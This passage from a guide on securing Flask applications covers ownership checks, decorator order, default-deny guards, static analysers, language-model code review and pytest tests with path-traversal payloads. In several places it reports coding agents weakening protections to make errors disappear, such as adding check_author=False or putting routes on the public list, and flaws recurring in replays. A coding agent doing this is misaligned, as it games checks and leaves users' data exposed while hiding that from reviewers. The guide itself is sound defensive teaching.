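An account has one email address, so the email handler can get everything it needs from `current_user`. A customer may have many invoices, so the request has to identify one of them.

OWASP illustrates the danger with a bank page whose address ends in `acct_id=901`. If the handler checks only for a login, a customer who changes the number to 523 will see the transactions of account 523. Long random numbers would be harder to guess, but OWASP doesn't consider them sufficient, and people can also expose them by sharing links or leaving them in browser histories.

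Flask's *Blog Blueprint*, part of the official tutorial, puts the ownership check in a helper function called `get_post`. It fetches a post, returns a 404 error if the post doesn't exist, and returns a 403 error ("Forbidden") if the logged-in user isn't its author. The same idea works for invoices:

```python
def get_own_invoice(id):
    invoice = find_invoice(id)
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)
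    if invoice.owner_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)
    return invoice

@app.route("/invoices/<int:id>/delete", methods=["POST"])
@login_required
def delete_invoice(id):
    invoice = get_own_invoice(id)
    remove(invoice)
    return "Invoice deleted"
```

The 403 error reveals that an invoice with that number exists. If that matters, the helper can return 404 in both cases.

The tutorial's delete handler is slightly more fragile than the invoice handler. It calls `get_post(id)`, ignores the result, and deletes the post by its ID. The call looks redundant, so a person or an agent tidying the code might remove it, which would also remove the ownership check. The invoice handler deletes the invoice that the helper returns, so removing the call would visibly break the handler.

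The tutorial's helper also accepts `check_author=False`, for pages where anyone may read a post. A reviewer should look at each use of this option, because an agent that runs into a 403 error might add it just to make the error go away.

Administrators' pages need a role check as well as a login check. *Authentication & Authorization Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, a guide from the European research network organisation GÉANT, shows a Flask handler for `/admin` that anyone can open. The repaired version adds `login_required` and returns a 403 error unless `current_user.is_admin` is true. GÉANT presents the unsafe handler as typical of AI-generated code but gives no measurements. The repair protects only the page itself, so if the page has a button that deletes users, the route behind the button needs the same two checks.

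### Guards that don't run

In every example so far, `@login_required` comes below `@app.route`. Reversing them leaves the route open:

```python
@login_required
@app.route("/settings")
def settings():
    return render_template("settings.html")
```

Python applies decorators from the bottom up, so this code has the same effect as:

```python
def settings():
    return render_template("settings.html")

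settings = app.route("/settings")(settings)
settings = login_required(settings)
```

The first assignment registers the plain function with Flask as the handler for `/settings`. The second creates a guarded version but doesn't register it, so requests still go to the plain function and the guard never runs.

According to Flask's *View Decorators*, `route()` must be the outermost (top) decorator. A login decorator mistakenly placed above it is hard to spot in review because it is only one line from where it should be. Testing the page while logged in won't reveal the mistake, but an anonymous request will.

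A developer can make this mistake while trying to fix an error caused by a missing line in a hand-written guard. Flask's example `login_required` uses `functools.wraps` to give the guarded function the same name as the original. Without it, every guarded handler has the same name, and Flask raises an error when the application tries to register a second one. Swapping the two decorators stops the error because Flask then registers the original functions, which have different names, but it also leaves both routes unprotected. Adding `@wraps(f)` to the guard fixes the error and keeps the protection.

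A guard inside the handler can fail too:

```python
if not current_user.is_authenticated:
    login_manager.unauthorized()
```

The second line should begin with `return`. If the application has a login page, `unauthorized()` creates a redirect to it, but Flask sends the redirect only if the handler returns it. Without `return`, the handler continues and performs the action even though the user isn't logged in. If the application has no login page, `unauthorized()` raises a 401 error, which stops the handler even without `return`. The code may therefore pass a test early in a project, then stop blocking users who aren't logged in when someone adds the login page.

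### Routes that miss the check

Even a correct authentication check protects only the routes it is attached to. In one JavaScript application that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent wrote a function, `validateApiKey`, that refuses requests without a key. JavaScript developers can attach such a check to a whole group of routes, but the agent attached it only to a new group under `/api/v1` and left 11 existing handlers without it. Judging by their names, two of these, `/extract-frames-scene` and `/whisper-transcribe`, process video and transcribe speech, which is costly work that strangers could have run at the owner's expense.

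Deng and colleagues call this incomplete change propagation, and they rated about two thirds of the 110 flaws in this category as high or critical severity. The category covers cases where an agent adds a check to new code without updating the old code, as happened here, and cases where it adds a new route without a check that the other routes already have.

CVE-2026-8335 follows the second pattern. It affects Aix-DB, an application that runs database queries. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, reports in its advisory *CVE-2026-8335* (2026) that the route `/llm/process_llm_out` lacked the token check that protected every other route. Anyone could, without logging in, send it any `SELECT` query, SQL's command for reading data, and receive the results. All versions up to 1.2.4 were vulnerable, and there was no patch when the advisory appeared on 10 June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8335*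 (2026) lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

The advisory shows that leaving one route unprotected can expose the database even when the developers have protected every other route. It isn't evidence about AI-written code, because it doesn't say who or what wrote the route.

Better instructions reduce such omissions. When Deng and colleagues replayed ten flaws of this type three times each, the flaw returned in 4 of 30 runs with the baseline request, 1 of 30 when the request asked for production-ready code, and 1 of 30 when the agent had a security skill. These numbers are small, and in both of the latter cases the check still depended on the agent adding it to each route.

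### Refusing by default

The alternative is to guard the whole application and list the exceptions. Flask can run a function before every request:

```python
PUBLIC = {"home", "products", "login", "register", "static"}

@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint in PUBLIC:
        return None
    if not current_user.is_authenticated:
        return login_manager.unauthorized()
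```

`request.endpoint` is Flask's name for the matched route, by default the name of the handler function. Flask calls the handler only if `require_login` returns `None`, so the second `return` matters for the same reason as in the handler above.

With this guard, new handlers require a login from the start, as a route like the one in Aix-DB would have. The guard would also have covered the 11 old handlers as soon as the agent added it.

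OWASP's cheat sheet recommends access checks that developers can configure for the whole application rather than for each function, since an attacker needs only one way in. OWASP's *Access controls*, a checklist for developers, likewise recommends checking every request unless the resource is public.

A few details need care:

- **The login page.** If `login` isn't on the list, the guard redirects strangers from the login page to the login page, and the browser eventually gives up.
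- **Static files.** Flask automatically creates a route called `static` for images and stylesheets. Without it on the list, the login page loses its styling. With it on the list, everything in that folder is public, so an application must not save private uploads there.
- **Exact names.** A test such as `request.path.startswith("/login")` would also open `/login-history`. This is the same mistake as accepting `images_private` because it begins with `images`.
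- **Addresses that don't exist.** Flask runs these functions before it raises a 404 error. A stranger who mistypes an address therefore sees the login page, while a logged-in user sees the error.
- **Calls from other websites.** Before some requests to another site, a browser sends a preliminary `OPTIONS` request without login details. `login_required` lets it through, but this guard refuses it. An application that other sites' pages call needs an exception for that method.

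The guard also can't protect anything that bypasses Flask. A web server in front of the application may send files from an uploads folder directly, and software wrapped around the application can answer requests before they reach Flask. Files sent by the web server need protection in its settings, or the developer can serve them through a Flask handler instead.

A developer can also apply a `before_request` function to a blueprint, Flask's term for a group of routes registered together. If all the administration routes are in one blueprint, a single function can check that the user is an administrator before any of them runs.

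### Choosing between the two

The main difference is what happens when someone forgets a route.

| | Guard on each route | Refusal by default |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten route | Stays open, and ordinary testing won't reveal it | Stays closed, and the first visitor who needs it will notice |
| What a reviewer sees | The guard is next to the handler | The guard and the public list are elsewhere in the code |
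| Typical mistake | No guard, or decorators in the wrong order | A private route on the public list |
| Adding it to an existing application | One route at a time | Anonymous visitors lose every public page that isn't on the list |

Guards on each route suit a mostly public site, such as a blog where only the author's few pages need a login. The tutorial's blog works this way. When most routes are private, refusing requests by default is safer, because a mistake usually leads to a user complaint rather than a leak.

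The weak point of requiring login by default is the list of public routes. An agent that gets a login page where it expected data can get past it by adding the route to the list. When Deng and colleagues replayed flaws that began with an agent weakening a protection to get rid of an error, the flaws returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs, the highest rate of any type. Reviewers should therefore ask why each new route on the list needs to be public. The list is short and in one place, so it is easier to check than decorators, which could be missing from any handler.

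The two approaches can be combined. An application can require login by default and still put `fresh_login_required` on the routes that change an email address or password. Both approaches still need ownership checks, because a login check that runs before the handler identifies the user but doesn't verify that the user owns the invoice the handler will fetch.

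## Scanning the code with static analysers

An application may have hundreds of handlers, which are hard to check by hand, but a static analyser can scan them all in minutes. It works well for finding path traversal, but missing authentication needs a different approach.

### Following a file name through the code

This is the core of Gemini's `/img` handler, with one operation per line:

```python
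name = request.args.get("name")
path = f"images/{name}"
return send_file(path)
```

An analyser that tracks taint works through it in three steps:

1. `request.args.get` is on the tool's list of sources, the places where untrusted data enters a program. The analyser marks `name` as tainted.
2. The f-string builds a new piece of text. It isn't a copy of `name`, but it contains `name`, so the analyser marks `path` as tainted too.
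3. `send_file` is on the list of sinks, the places where tainted data can do harm. A tainted value reaches it, so the analyser reports a finding.

The analyser relies on its two lists and on rules about which operations pass taint along, without running the handler or trying a name such as `../app.py`. The rules are necessary because most file handlers put the visitor's text into a longer path. A tool that followed only exact copies would stop tracking the text at the f-string.

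An analyser stops tracing a value once it passes through a sanitiser suited to the sink. If the first line were `name = secure_filename(request.args.get("name", ""))`, an analyser that accepts `secure_filename` as a sanitiser would treat the result as clean and report nothing. Each sanitiser counts only for certain sinks. Escaping `<` and `>` makes text safe to display on a web page but leaves `../` intact, so it shouldn't end a trace that leads to `send_file`.

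A containment check is harder for a tool to handle because it controls whether the handler continues but leaves the path unchanged. The analyser has to work out which lines can run after the check succeeds, and treat the path as clean only on those lines.

### What CodeQL accepts as safe

CodeQL's checks are called queries, and its main query for path traversal is `py/path-injection`. According to GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, the query belongs to the standard set for scanning Python and has "high" precision, which is GitHub's own label, not a measured percentage. Its sources include data from web requests, and its sinks are operations that use a file path, such as `open` and `send_file`.

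The query also takes account of the order in which a program cleans and checks a path. GitHub's *Module PathInjectionConfig* describes two states that a tainted path can be in:

| State | When a path is in it | Effect of checking how the path begins |
|---|---|---|
| `NotNormalized` | From the source onwards | None, so the path stays tainted |
| `NormalizedUnchecked` | After a function such as `os.path.normpath` has removed the `..` steps | The path becomes safe |

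This matches the rule for hand-written checks, which must also resolve the `..` steps first.

GitHub's documentation illustrates the query with three Flask handlers, two unsafe and one marked as good, but the good one contains the prefix mistake described earlier. It joins the visitor's file name to `/server/static/images`, normalises the result, and refuses it unless it starts with `/server/static/images`. Because that prefix has no slash at the end, `../images_private/payroll.png` passes, although GitHub states that the resulting path is safe whatever the visitor enters.

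A developer or a model could copy the example, get a clean scan, and still expose any neighbouring folder whose name begins with `images`. A clean result means the query found a check it accepts in the right place, so the reviewer still has to read the check.

CodeQL doesn't count the file name argument of `send_from_directory` as dangerous, which explains why watsonx's handler produced no path traversal finding. The CodeQL contributor owen-mc (2026) proposed recording this as an exemption from the list of sinks, because the function doesn't clean the name for use elsewhere. The exemption covers only the file name, so CodeQL should still report a folder that the visitor controls, as in Pixee's faulty repair.

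Archives have their own queries. GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists five queries under CWE-22, and the four besides `py/path-injection` all concern unpacking archives.

GitHub sometimes finds that a sanitiser on its list doesn't work. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (August 2026) reports that GitHub removed Java's `getName()` and Go's `filepath.Rel` from the sanitisers in its path traversal queries. `getName()` returns the last part of a path, which can be `..`, so it was never a complete defence. Earlier versions of CodeQL could have missed flaws in code that relied on either function.

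Neither change affects Python, but both are reasons to scan old code again after an update. GitHub automatically installs new versions of CodeQL for projects that use its scanning service on github.com. Teams that run CodeQL on their own machines have to update it themselves.

### Semgrep and Bandit

Semgrep searches for patterns that look like ordinary code with gaps. One of its public rules, *python.flask.security.secure-static-file-serve.avoid_send_file_without_path_sanitization*, warns about `send_file` and recommends `send_from_directory`. Someone might expect from the rule's name that it would catch Gemini's handler.

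The Semgrep rule doesn't match Gemini's handler. It matches only a handler that takes a single argument called `filename` and passes it straight to `send_file`. Gemini's handler takes no arguments, reads the name from `request.args`, and passes a longer path to `send_file`. Renaming `filename` to `name` in a handler that the rule does match would also prevent the finding. Semgrep gives the rule "low" confidence.

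Semgrep can track taint as well, if the rule asks for it. Trail of Bits' *Semgrep rule creator*, a guide from a security company, recommends this over patterns that match only one exact form. An invented rule for `/img` could look like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: visitor-path-to-send-file
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: A value from the request reaches send_file.
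    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: flask.request.args.get(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - pattern: flask.send_file(...)
    pattern-sanitizers:
      - pattern: find_image(...)
```

This rule catches Gemini's handler because taint passes through the f-string. The last entry marks `find_image`, the containment check from the section on file names, as a sanitiser. Without that entry, Semgrep would also report `send_file(find_image(name))`, which is safe. A real project would need more sources, such as form fields, route parameters and the names of uploaded files. Trail of Bits requires tests for every rule, including examples of safe code that the rule must not flag.

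Semgrep also has more than 100 "Pro" rules for Python, which cover Flask and can follow data from one file to another. This matters when a handler in one file reads the file name from the request and a helper in another file opens it. Reviewers therefore need to know which rules ran before they rely on a Semgrep scan that found nothing.

Bandit, a free, Python-only analyser, has a narrower scope. It examines individual calls and settings and doesn't follow a value from one line to the next. Its standard checks cover Flask's debug mode and unsafe unpacking of tar archives, but they don't detect missing authentication or a file name passed from `request.args` to `send_file`. A team that uses only Bandit has no automatic check for either flaw in a handler like `/img` or `/change-email`.

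### A false alarm and a miss

Putting a path check in one shared helper is good practice because developers can fix it in one place, but an analyser may then flag file operations whose paths have already been checked. The *CodeQL Alert Dismissal Registry* of podcast_scraper, a small open-source project that uses FastAPI (another Python web framework), records an example. The project's helpers normalise each path and then check how it begins, which is the sequence CodeQL looks for, but CodeQL still flagged the file operations.

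Between 6 April and 2 May 2026, the project dismissed 89 path injection alerts one by one as false alarms, plus a large batch on a single day. The project says this is because CodeQL recognises the check only if it is in the same function as the file operation. That can't be the whole explanation, because according to the log, some of the dismissed alerts were for code that did have the check in the same function.

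These are the project's own judgements, and most entries give the same short reason. Under the log's instructions, a coding agent can also dismiss alerts of this type without asking anyone, as long as it has verified the chain of checks. That saves work, but after 89 false alarms an agent or a person may expect the next alert to be false too, and an alert for a real flaw would have the same label.

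A better remedy is to describe the helper to the tool. GitHub's *Module Path* provides classes for adding a project's own normalisation functions and safety checks to CodeQL, much as the Semgrep rule above names `find_image`. A mistake in the description would hide real flaws wherever the project uses the helper, so someone should test the helper thoroughly first.

A missed vulnerability is more dangerous than a false alarm because the analyser shows no warning. In *Missing taint flow*, Cheap-Cheer (2025) asked CodeQL's developers why the tool had lost track of a value. They answered that CodeQL follows a path join written with `/`, which also means division in Python, only if it can tell that the left side is a `Path` object.

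The following invented handler could run into this problem. Its folder comes from a settings file that the application loads when it starts.

```python
def in_folder(folder, name):
    return folder / name

@app.route("/img")
def img():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return send_file(in_folder(settings.IMAGES, name))
```

The handler is as vulnerable as Gemini's. But if CodeQL can't resolve `settings.IMAGES`, it stops tracing the data inside `in_folder` and reports nothing. Models often write small wrappers like `in_folder` when asked for tidy code.

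Projects can extend CodeQL to cover such cases. GitHub's *Module Customizations* gives the examples of adding sources and taint-propagation steps for frameworks that the standard library doesn't model. To check whether they need an extension, developers can write a deliberately unsafe handler on a separate branch, using the project's own wrappers, and scan it. If the scan doesn't flag that handler, a lack of alerts elsewhere is weak evidence that the rest of the code is safe.

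There is little evidence on how often analysers err on AI-written code. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample of findings by hand, but it covered many types of flaw. They drew the sample from what the tools had reported, so it also can't show how many flaws the tools missed.

### Why missing authentication leaves no trace

The unsafe `change_email` handler also takes data from the visitor. An analyser could follow the new address from `request.form` into the user's record and then to `save`, but the handler is supposed to send it there. The repaired version, with `login_required` and a password check, sends the address to `save` by the same route, so the data flow alone doesn't distinguish the two versions.

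Declaring `save` a sink and `login_required` a sanitiser wouldn't help either. A login check doesn't clean the data, and the registration handler has to save form data from people who don't have an account yet. Some unguarded handlers also have no source. For example, a handler at `/invoices/export` that returns every invoice takes no input from the visitor, so taint tracking has no data to follow.

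An analyser can instead check whether a guard runs before the handler does its work. To do this, it needs to recognise the application's guards and have a list of sensitive actions. It may be able to identify the guards from the code, but not which actions are sensitive, as in Flask's `/users` example.

CodeQL doesn't check Python code for missing authentication. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) counts 497 security queries in the default set across all languages, but GitHub's table for Python has no entry for CWE-306 (missing authentication), CWE-862 (missing authorisation) or CWE-863 (incorrect authorisation). Morkonda and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o look for missing authentication.

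The table includes some queries about login code, such as those that look for a fixed secret key in a Flask application or for login tokens whose signature the program never verifies. These queries only detect mistakes in code the developer wrote, so an application with no login code would pass them all.

Some commercial tools look for missing authorization. AWS's *Missing authorization* describes a Python detector, rated high severity, that recommends access checks on "all access points". Someone still has to decide which routes without checks are meant to be public and which are mistakes.

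### Flagging routes without a guard

If a project has one standard way to require a login, a rule can look for routes that don't use it. Semgrep's *Rule ideas* suggests this for a Flask application where every route should have an authentication decorator, and estimates that the rule takes 15 minutes to write. An invented version for Flask-Login is short:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: route-without-login
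    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This route has no login_required decorator.
    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          @app.route(...)
          def $HANDLER(...):
              ...
      - pattern-not: |
          @app.route(...)
          @login_required
          def $HANDLER(...):
              ...
```

The first pattern finds every handler with a route, and the second excludes those with the decorator. A team can run the rule automatically on each proposed change and block any that adds a route without the decorator. An agent that omits the decorator then gets an error immediately, instead of a page that works even for users who haven't logged in.

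The rule takes the code at face value, so it makes mistakes in both directions:

- **Routes it doesn't see.** Developers can register a route with `@app.get`, through a blueprint, or by calling `app.add_url_rule`. This rule matches only `@app.route`.
- **Guards it doesn't see.** If the application refuses strangers in a `before_request` function, the rule reports every route even though all of them are safe.
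- **Guards that don't work.** The rule looks for a decorator's name. It can't tell whether the function behind that name refuses anyone, and it may accept a decorator above `@app.route`, where it never runs.

A ready-made tool called route-detect can save some of the work by listing an application's routes along with their authentication and authorisation. The security company Red Canary, which describes the tool, blames forgotten checks partly on frameworks that leave authentication for the developer to add, and gives a Flask handler as an example. According to PyPI's *route-detect*, the tool supports Flask and uses Semgrep to search the code, so it may also miss guards that aren't written next to the handler.

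### An example with 40 routes

The main problem with a rule like this is that some routes are public on purpose. For example, a shop might have 40 routes. Twelve are meant to be public, such as the product pages and the login page, and 25 have a working guard. The other three, `/change-email`, `/invoices/export` and `/admin/reindex`, should have a guard, but somebody forgot to add it.

The rule reports all 15 routes that have no guard. Twelve of these are public, so four out of five findings are false alarms. If the developers give the tool a list of the public routes, it reports only the three real flaws.

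| Rule | Findings | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every route without a guard | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Report every route that has no guard and isn't on the public list | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The list helps even more later. Suppose the developers repair the three routes, and next month an agent adds a new one without a guard. With the list, the number of findings rises from zero to one, whereas under the plain rule it rises from 12 to 13, which is easy to overlook.

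The result depends on the list being right, so someone who understands the shop has to look at each of the 15 routes and decide whether it belongs on the list. That might take half an hour. Running the plain rule once and accepting all 15 results as the starting point, so that the tool reports only new problems, gives a clean report on the first day but hides all three flaws for good.

A list can also record more than "public" or "not public". The table of routes and user types from the section on logins can become a small file, and a script can compare it with the routes that Flask has registered:

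```python
POLICY = {
    "home": "public",
    "login": "public",
    "static": "public",
    "change_email": "login",
    "delete_product": "administrator",
    # and so on, with one entry for each handler
}

handlers = {rule.endpoint for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules()}
undecided = handlers - set(POLICY)
if undecided:
    raise SystemExit(f"No access rule for: {sorted(undecided)}")
```

The script has to load the application, so this isn't strictly static analysis. But it finds every route that exists after loading, however the developer registered it. It stops with an error when a new handler has no entry, so somebody has to make a decision before the code goes live.

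The script doesn't check that the application enforces the decision, so a handler can have the entry "login" but no guard. The team also needs the guard rule, or a test that sends each protected route a request without logging in. None of these methods checks ownership, so a route that requires a login counts as guarded even if it shows customers each other's invoices.

### Review by a language model

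A language model can read a handler called `delete_product` and infer that it should require authentication, which pattern matching cannot do. It is still unclear how reliably a model does this across a whole application.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of both agents on 11 open-source Python applications, most of them large, totalling more than 800,000 lines. Semgrep asked each agent to look for one type of flaw at a time, and its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. The table shows how many findings were real for the flaw types relevant here. "Another user's record" covers missing ownership checks, known as insecure direct object references (IDOR).

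| Type of flaw | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Another user's record | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |

Most of the findings were wrong, for both flaws and both agents. The prompt may partly explain this. Whether or not the application had any vulnerabilities of the given type, the prompt said that people had reported several and asked the agent to find them all. An agent that accepts this claim will keep looking until it has something to report. "Authentication bypass" is also a wider category than missing authentication, since it includes checks that exist but can be bypassed.

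The results also varied from run to run. Semgrep repeated the search for IDOR three times on three of the applications. On one of them, the same prompt produced 3, 6 and then 11 findings, and the three sets only partly overlapped. A single clean review is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

Claude Code also has a command, `/security-review`, that examines proposed changes for security flaws. Semgrep ran it on three whole applications and got one finding, a cross-site scripting flaw. The command isn't meant for whole applications, so this is weak evidence of how well it reviews a single new handler.

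Newer models raise far fewer false alarms, but they miss most flaws. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) compares several ways of using these models on projects whose flaws Semgrep's researchers had already identified. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw |
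|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's own review product, with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

At these rates, Opus 4.8 with a prompt would report about 18 findings in a set of projects with 100 real flaws. About 13 of the findings would be real, and it would miss the other 87 flaws. Someone who read only the findings would probably be impressed, since most of them are right.

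Semgrep's explanation is that models judge individual routes well but are bad at deciding where to look. When they explored an application on their own, they missed up to 90% of its routes. Semgrep's product first uses ordinary program analysis to list the routes and dangerous operations, then gives them to the model one at a time. With the same model, recall is more than three times as high.

Semgrep sells the winning product, and it also chose the projects and defined the flaws. But it worked on the prompt for the competing models, which roughly doubled their recall and cut its own product's lead from seven or eight times to 3.5 times. Semgrep's product still missed more than half of the flaws. The published figures combine different types of flaw, with no separate rates for path traversal or missing authentication.

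The closest result on access checks is a Semgrep test of authorisation, which ran three systems against 275 hand-checked IDOR cases, some real and some harmless. Semgrep's own product found 59.9% of the real ones, Claude Security with Anthropic's Mythos model found 13.9%, and OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. All of these cases involve reaching another user's record, so a system might do better or worse at detecting a handler with no login check.

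Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* reports that models also do worse when the authorisation code is spread over several files, or when the framework applies it without any mention in the handler. For example, a model given only the handler can't tell that a `before_request` function protects the route by refusing requests by default.

These results suggest a way to use a model for this work. A script lists the routes, and the model gets them one at a time, together with the code that runs before every request and the list of public routes. The question shouldn't assume that there is a flaw:

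> This is the handler for `/invoices/export`, along with the application's `before_request` function and its list of public routes. Which line stops a visitor who hasn't logged in? If no line does, say so.

For the shop with 40 routes, this means 40 short questions. If the model's output includes a line, a reviewer can check whether that line works as described. The same approach works for path traversal, using a list of file operations and asking which line keeps each path inside its folder.

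## Testing the running application and repairing the code

A request to the running application can often show whether a flaw suspected from a scan or review is real. Testing also finds flaws that scans miss. In the small study where Claude Code built six applications twice, Andročec confirmed 75 flaws. Static analysers alone found 28, scanners that probe a running application alone found 24, and manual tests alone found 11. More than one method found the other 12. The worst flaw, which only manual testing revealed, was a signing secret in the source code that let anyone forge another user's login token.

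Such tests should run on a copy of one's own application with a throwaway database, because a request to an unguarded delete handler will delete data.

### Requesting a file outside the folder

Flask includes a test client that sends requests to an application without starting a server. Flask's documentation uses it with pytest, a testing framework that runs every function whose name starts with `test_`. Functions called fixtures provide objects that several tests need, such as the application (`app`) and its test client (`client`).

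A traversal test needs a file that the handler must never send. A harmless marker file with known text is better than `/etc/passwd`, because the tester controls where it is. This fixture puts one in the application's folder, directly above `images`, and removes it afterwards:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import pytest

@pytest.fixture()
def marker(app):
    path = Path(app.root_path).resolve() / "marker.png"
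    path.write_text("MARKER-7391")
    yield path
    path.unlink()
```

The marker's name ends in `.png` so that the test catches handlers that check only the extension. Such a handler would reject `marker.txt` and pass the test while still exposing every image on the server.

The test requests the marker in four ways:

```python
def test_img_stays_in_folder(client, marker):
    for query in [
        {"name": "../marker.png"},    # relative path
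        {"name": str(marker)},        # full path
        "name=..%2fmarker.png",       # encoded slash
        "name=..%252fmarker.png",     # slash encoded twice
    ]:
        response = client.get("/img", query_string=query)
        assert "MARKER-7391" not in response.text
        assert response.status_code == 404
```

According to Werkzeug's *Testing WSGI Applications*, the client encodes a dictionary of query parameters but leaves a string unchanged, so the last two lines pass the query as a string. Flask decodes `%2f` to a slash, so the handler receives `../marker.png`. It decodes the `%25` in `%252f` to a percent sign, so the handler receives `..%2fmarker.png`. That name is harmless unless the handler decodes it again after checking it.

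If the marker's text appears in the response, the flaw is real. If only the status code is wrong, the handler didn't leak the file but failed to refuse the request properly. Some failures will appear as Python errors because, as the unofficial guide *setting up for testing* explains, Flask's testing mode passes exceptions to the test instead of returning a 500 error. For example, Gemini's handler would raise `FileNotFoundError` for the full path.

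A few more names target the faulty checks described earlier:

| Name to request | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|
| `....//marker.png` | The handler deletes `../` only once |
| `../images_private/marker.png`, with a second marker there | The handler compares the start of the path without a final slash |
| `..\marker.png`, on Windows | The handler looks only for forward slashes |

A handler that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so a legitimate image needs a test too:

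```python
def test_img_sends_image(app, client):
    response = client.get("/img", query_string={"name": "cat.png"})
    expected = Path(app.root_path) / "images" / "cat.png"
    assert response.status_code == 200
    assert response.data == expected.read_bytes()
```

This test fails for watsonx's original handler, which never received the name from the query string. It's also worth running the traversal test once against Gemini's handler. If that handler passes, the marker is probably in the wrong place, and a pass for the repaired handler wouldn't show that the repair worked.

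Upload handlers need a different test because they write files. Flask's test client lets the tester choose the name of an uploaded file:

```python
from io import BytesIO

def test_upload_cannot_replace_file(client, marker):
    client.post("/upload", data={
        "file": (BytesIO(b"new"), "../marker.png", "image/png"),
    })
    assert marker.read_text() == "MARKER-7391"
```

This test assumes that the uploads folder is directly inside the application's folder. A handler that does not overwrite existing files would pass the test even if it could create new ones outside the uploads folder. The tester should therefore also upload a file as `../new.png` and check that `new.png` does not appear in the application's folder.

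File names can also arrive in cookies. *5.0 Authorization Testing*, by 0xa1mn, describes a site that stores the name of a page style in a cookie, and an attacker who replaces that name with `../../../../etc/passwd`. The test client can set cookies, so the same marker works there.

### Sending every request without a login

To test the guards, a script can go through Flask's list of routes, skip those on the `PUBLIC` list, and request the rest without logging in.

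```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

def refused(response):
    if response.status_code == 401:
        return True
    return (response.status_code == 302
            and urlsplit(response.location).path == "/login")

def test_strangers_are_refused(app):
    not_refused = []
    for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules():
        if rule.endpoint in PUBLIC:
            continue
        _, path = rule.build({name: 1 for name in rule.arguments})
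        for method in rule.methods - {"HEAD", "OPTIONS"}:
            response = app.test_client().open(path, method=method)
            if not refused(response):
                not_refused.append((method, path, response.status_code))
    assert not_refused == []
```

If a route contains a placeholder, such as `/invoices/<int:id>/delete`, the test fills in the number 1. It uses a new client for each request, so a cookie set by one route can't authenticate the next request.

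For the shop with 40 routes, the test might report:

| Method | Route | Status code |
|---|---|---|
| POST | `/change-email` | 400 |
| GET | `/invoices/export` | 200 |
| POST | `/admin/reindex` | 200 |

The 400 error is easy to misread as a refusal. The test sent no form, so the handler failed when it tried to read the old email address. A working guard would have stopped the request before that point, so the error shows that the route was open. A test that checked only for status 200 would have missed this. Other code can also cause a 400 error, such as protection against forged requests from other websites. It helps to switch that protection off for this test and check it separately.

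Many handlers redirect the browser after they finish their work, so a redirect counts as a refusal only if it leads to the login page. Flask's test client doesn't follow redirects by default, so the test can check where they lead.

*test auth*, a test file from a Flask project called ATST, takes the same approach but can miss flaws. It checks that every protected route redirects unauthenticated users to the home page, so an unguarded handler that redirects there after doing its work would pass. It sends only GET and POST requests, so it misses routes that accept only PUT or DELETE. It also skips any address containing `/static`, so it would not test a private route such as `/reports/static-copy`. A later version of *test auth* avoids this last problem by listing public routes by their names in Flask.

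Tests should send requests through the test client, because calling a handler function directly can give the wrong result. If `login_required` is mistakenly placed above `@app.route`, a test that calls `settings()` directly runs the guarded version and passes, although the page is open to everyone. A direct call can also make an application that requires login by default look unprotected, because Flask's `test_request_context` sets up a request without running `before_request` functions.

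### Testing with a second user

To check ownership, which the login test doesn't cover, the tester needs two accounts and a record that belongs to one of them. Here, `log_in` submits the login form, and invoice 17 belongs to the first account.

```python
def test_only_owner_can_delete(app):
    owner, other = app.test_client(), app.test_client()
    log_in(owner, "owner@example.com")
    log_in(other, "other@example.com")

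    assert other.post("/invoices/17/delete").status_code in (403, 404)
    assert owner.get("/invoices/17").status_code == 200
    assert owner.post("/invoices/17/delete").status_code == 200
```

After the other customer's attempt, the owner opens the invoice to confirm that it still exists. Without that line, the test could pass because there was no invoice 17. The last line confirms that the owner can still delete it.

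Flask's documentation also shows how to skip the login form by writing a user's ID directly into the session. This is faster, but it doesn't test whether the login handler stores the right ID.

For `/change-email`, the second user should submit their own password with the first user's address in an `old_email` field. The first user's address must stay the same. This test catches handlers that check one account's password and then change another account's address.

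Applications with several roles need tests for more combinations of role and operation. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* puts these in a file that lists each operation, the roles allowed to use it and the expected status codes. One test runs as an anonymous user, one as an ordinary user and one as an administrator. The tests report any role that is wrongly allowed or refused access. OWASP recommends running them for each new release, because most authorisation problems arise when developers add or change features without checking how this affects access.

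The table of routes and user types from the section on logins could serve as this file. It wouldn't replace the test with two customers, though, since both customers have the same role.

Logout is also worth testing. G5 Cybersecurity's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema*, a copy of OWASP's testing guide, includes a check for whether a visitor can still reach a protected page after logging out.

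### What the tests can miss

Passing the traversal test shows only that one handler rejected the tested names on one machine. It doesn't cover a symbolic link inside `images` or another handler that reads the same files. The test client also bypasses any web server in front of Flask, so files which that server serves directly need separate tests against a deployed copy.

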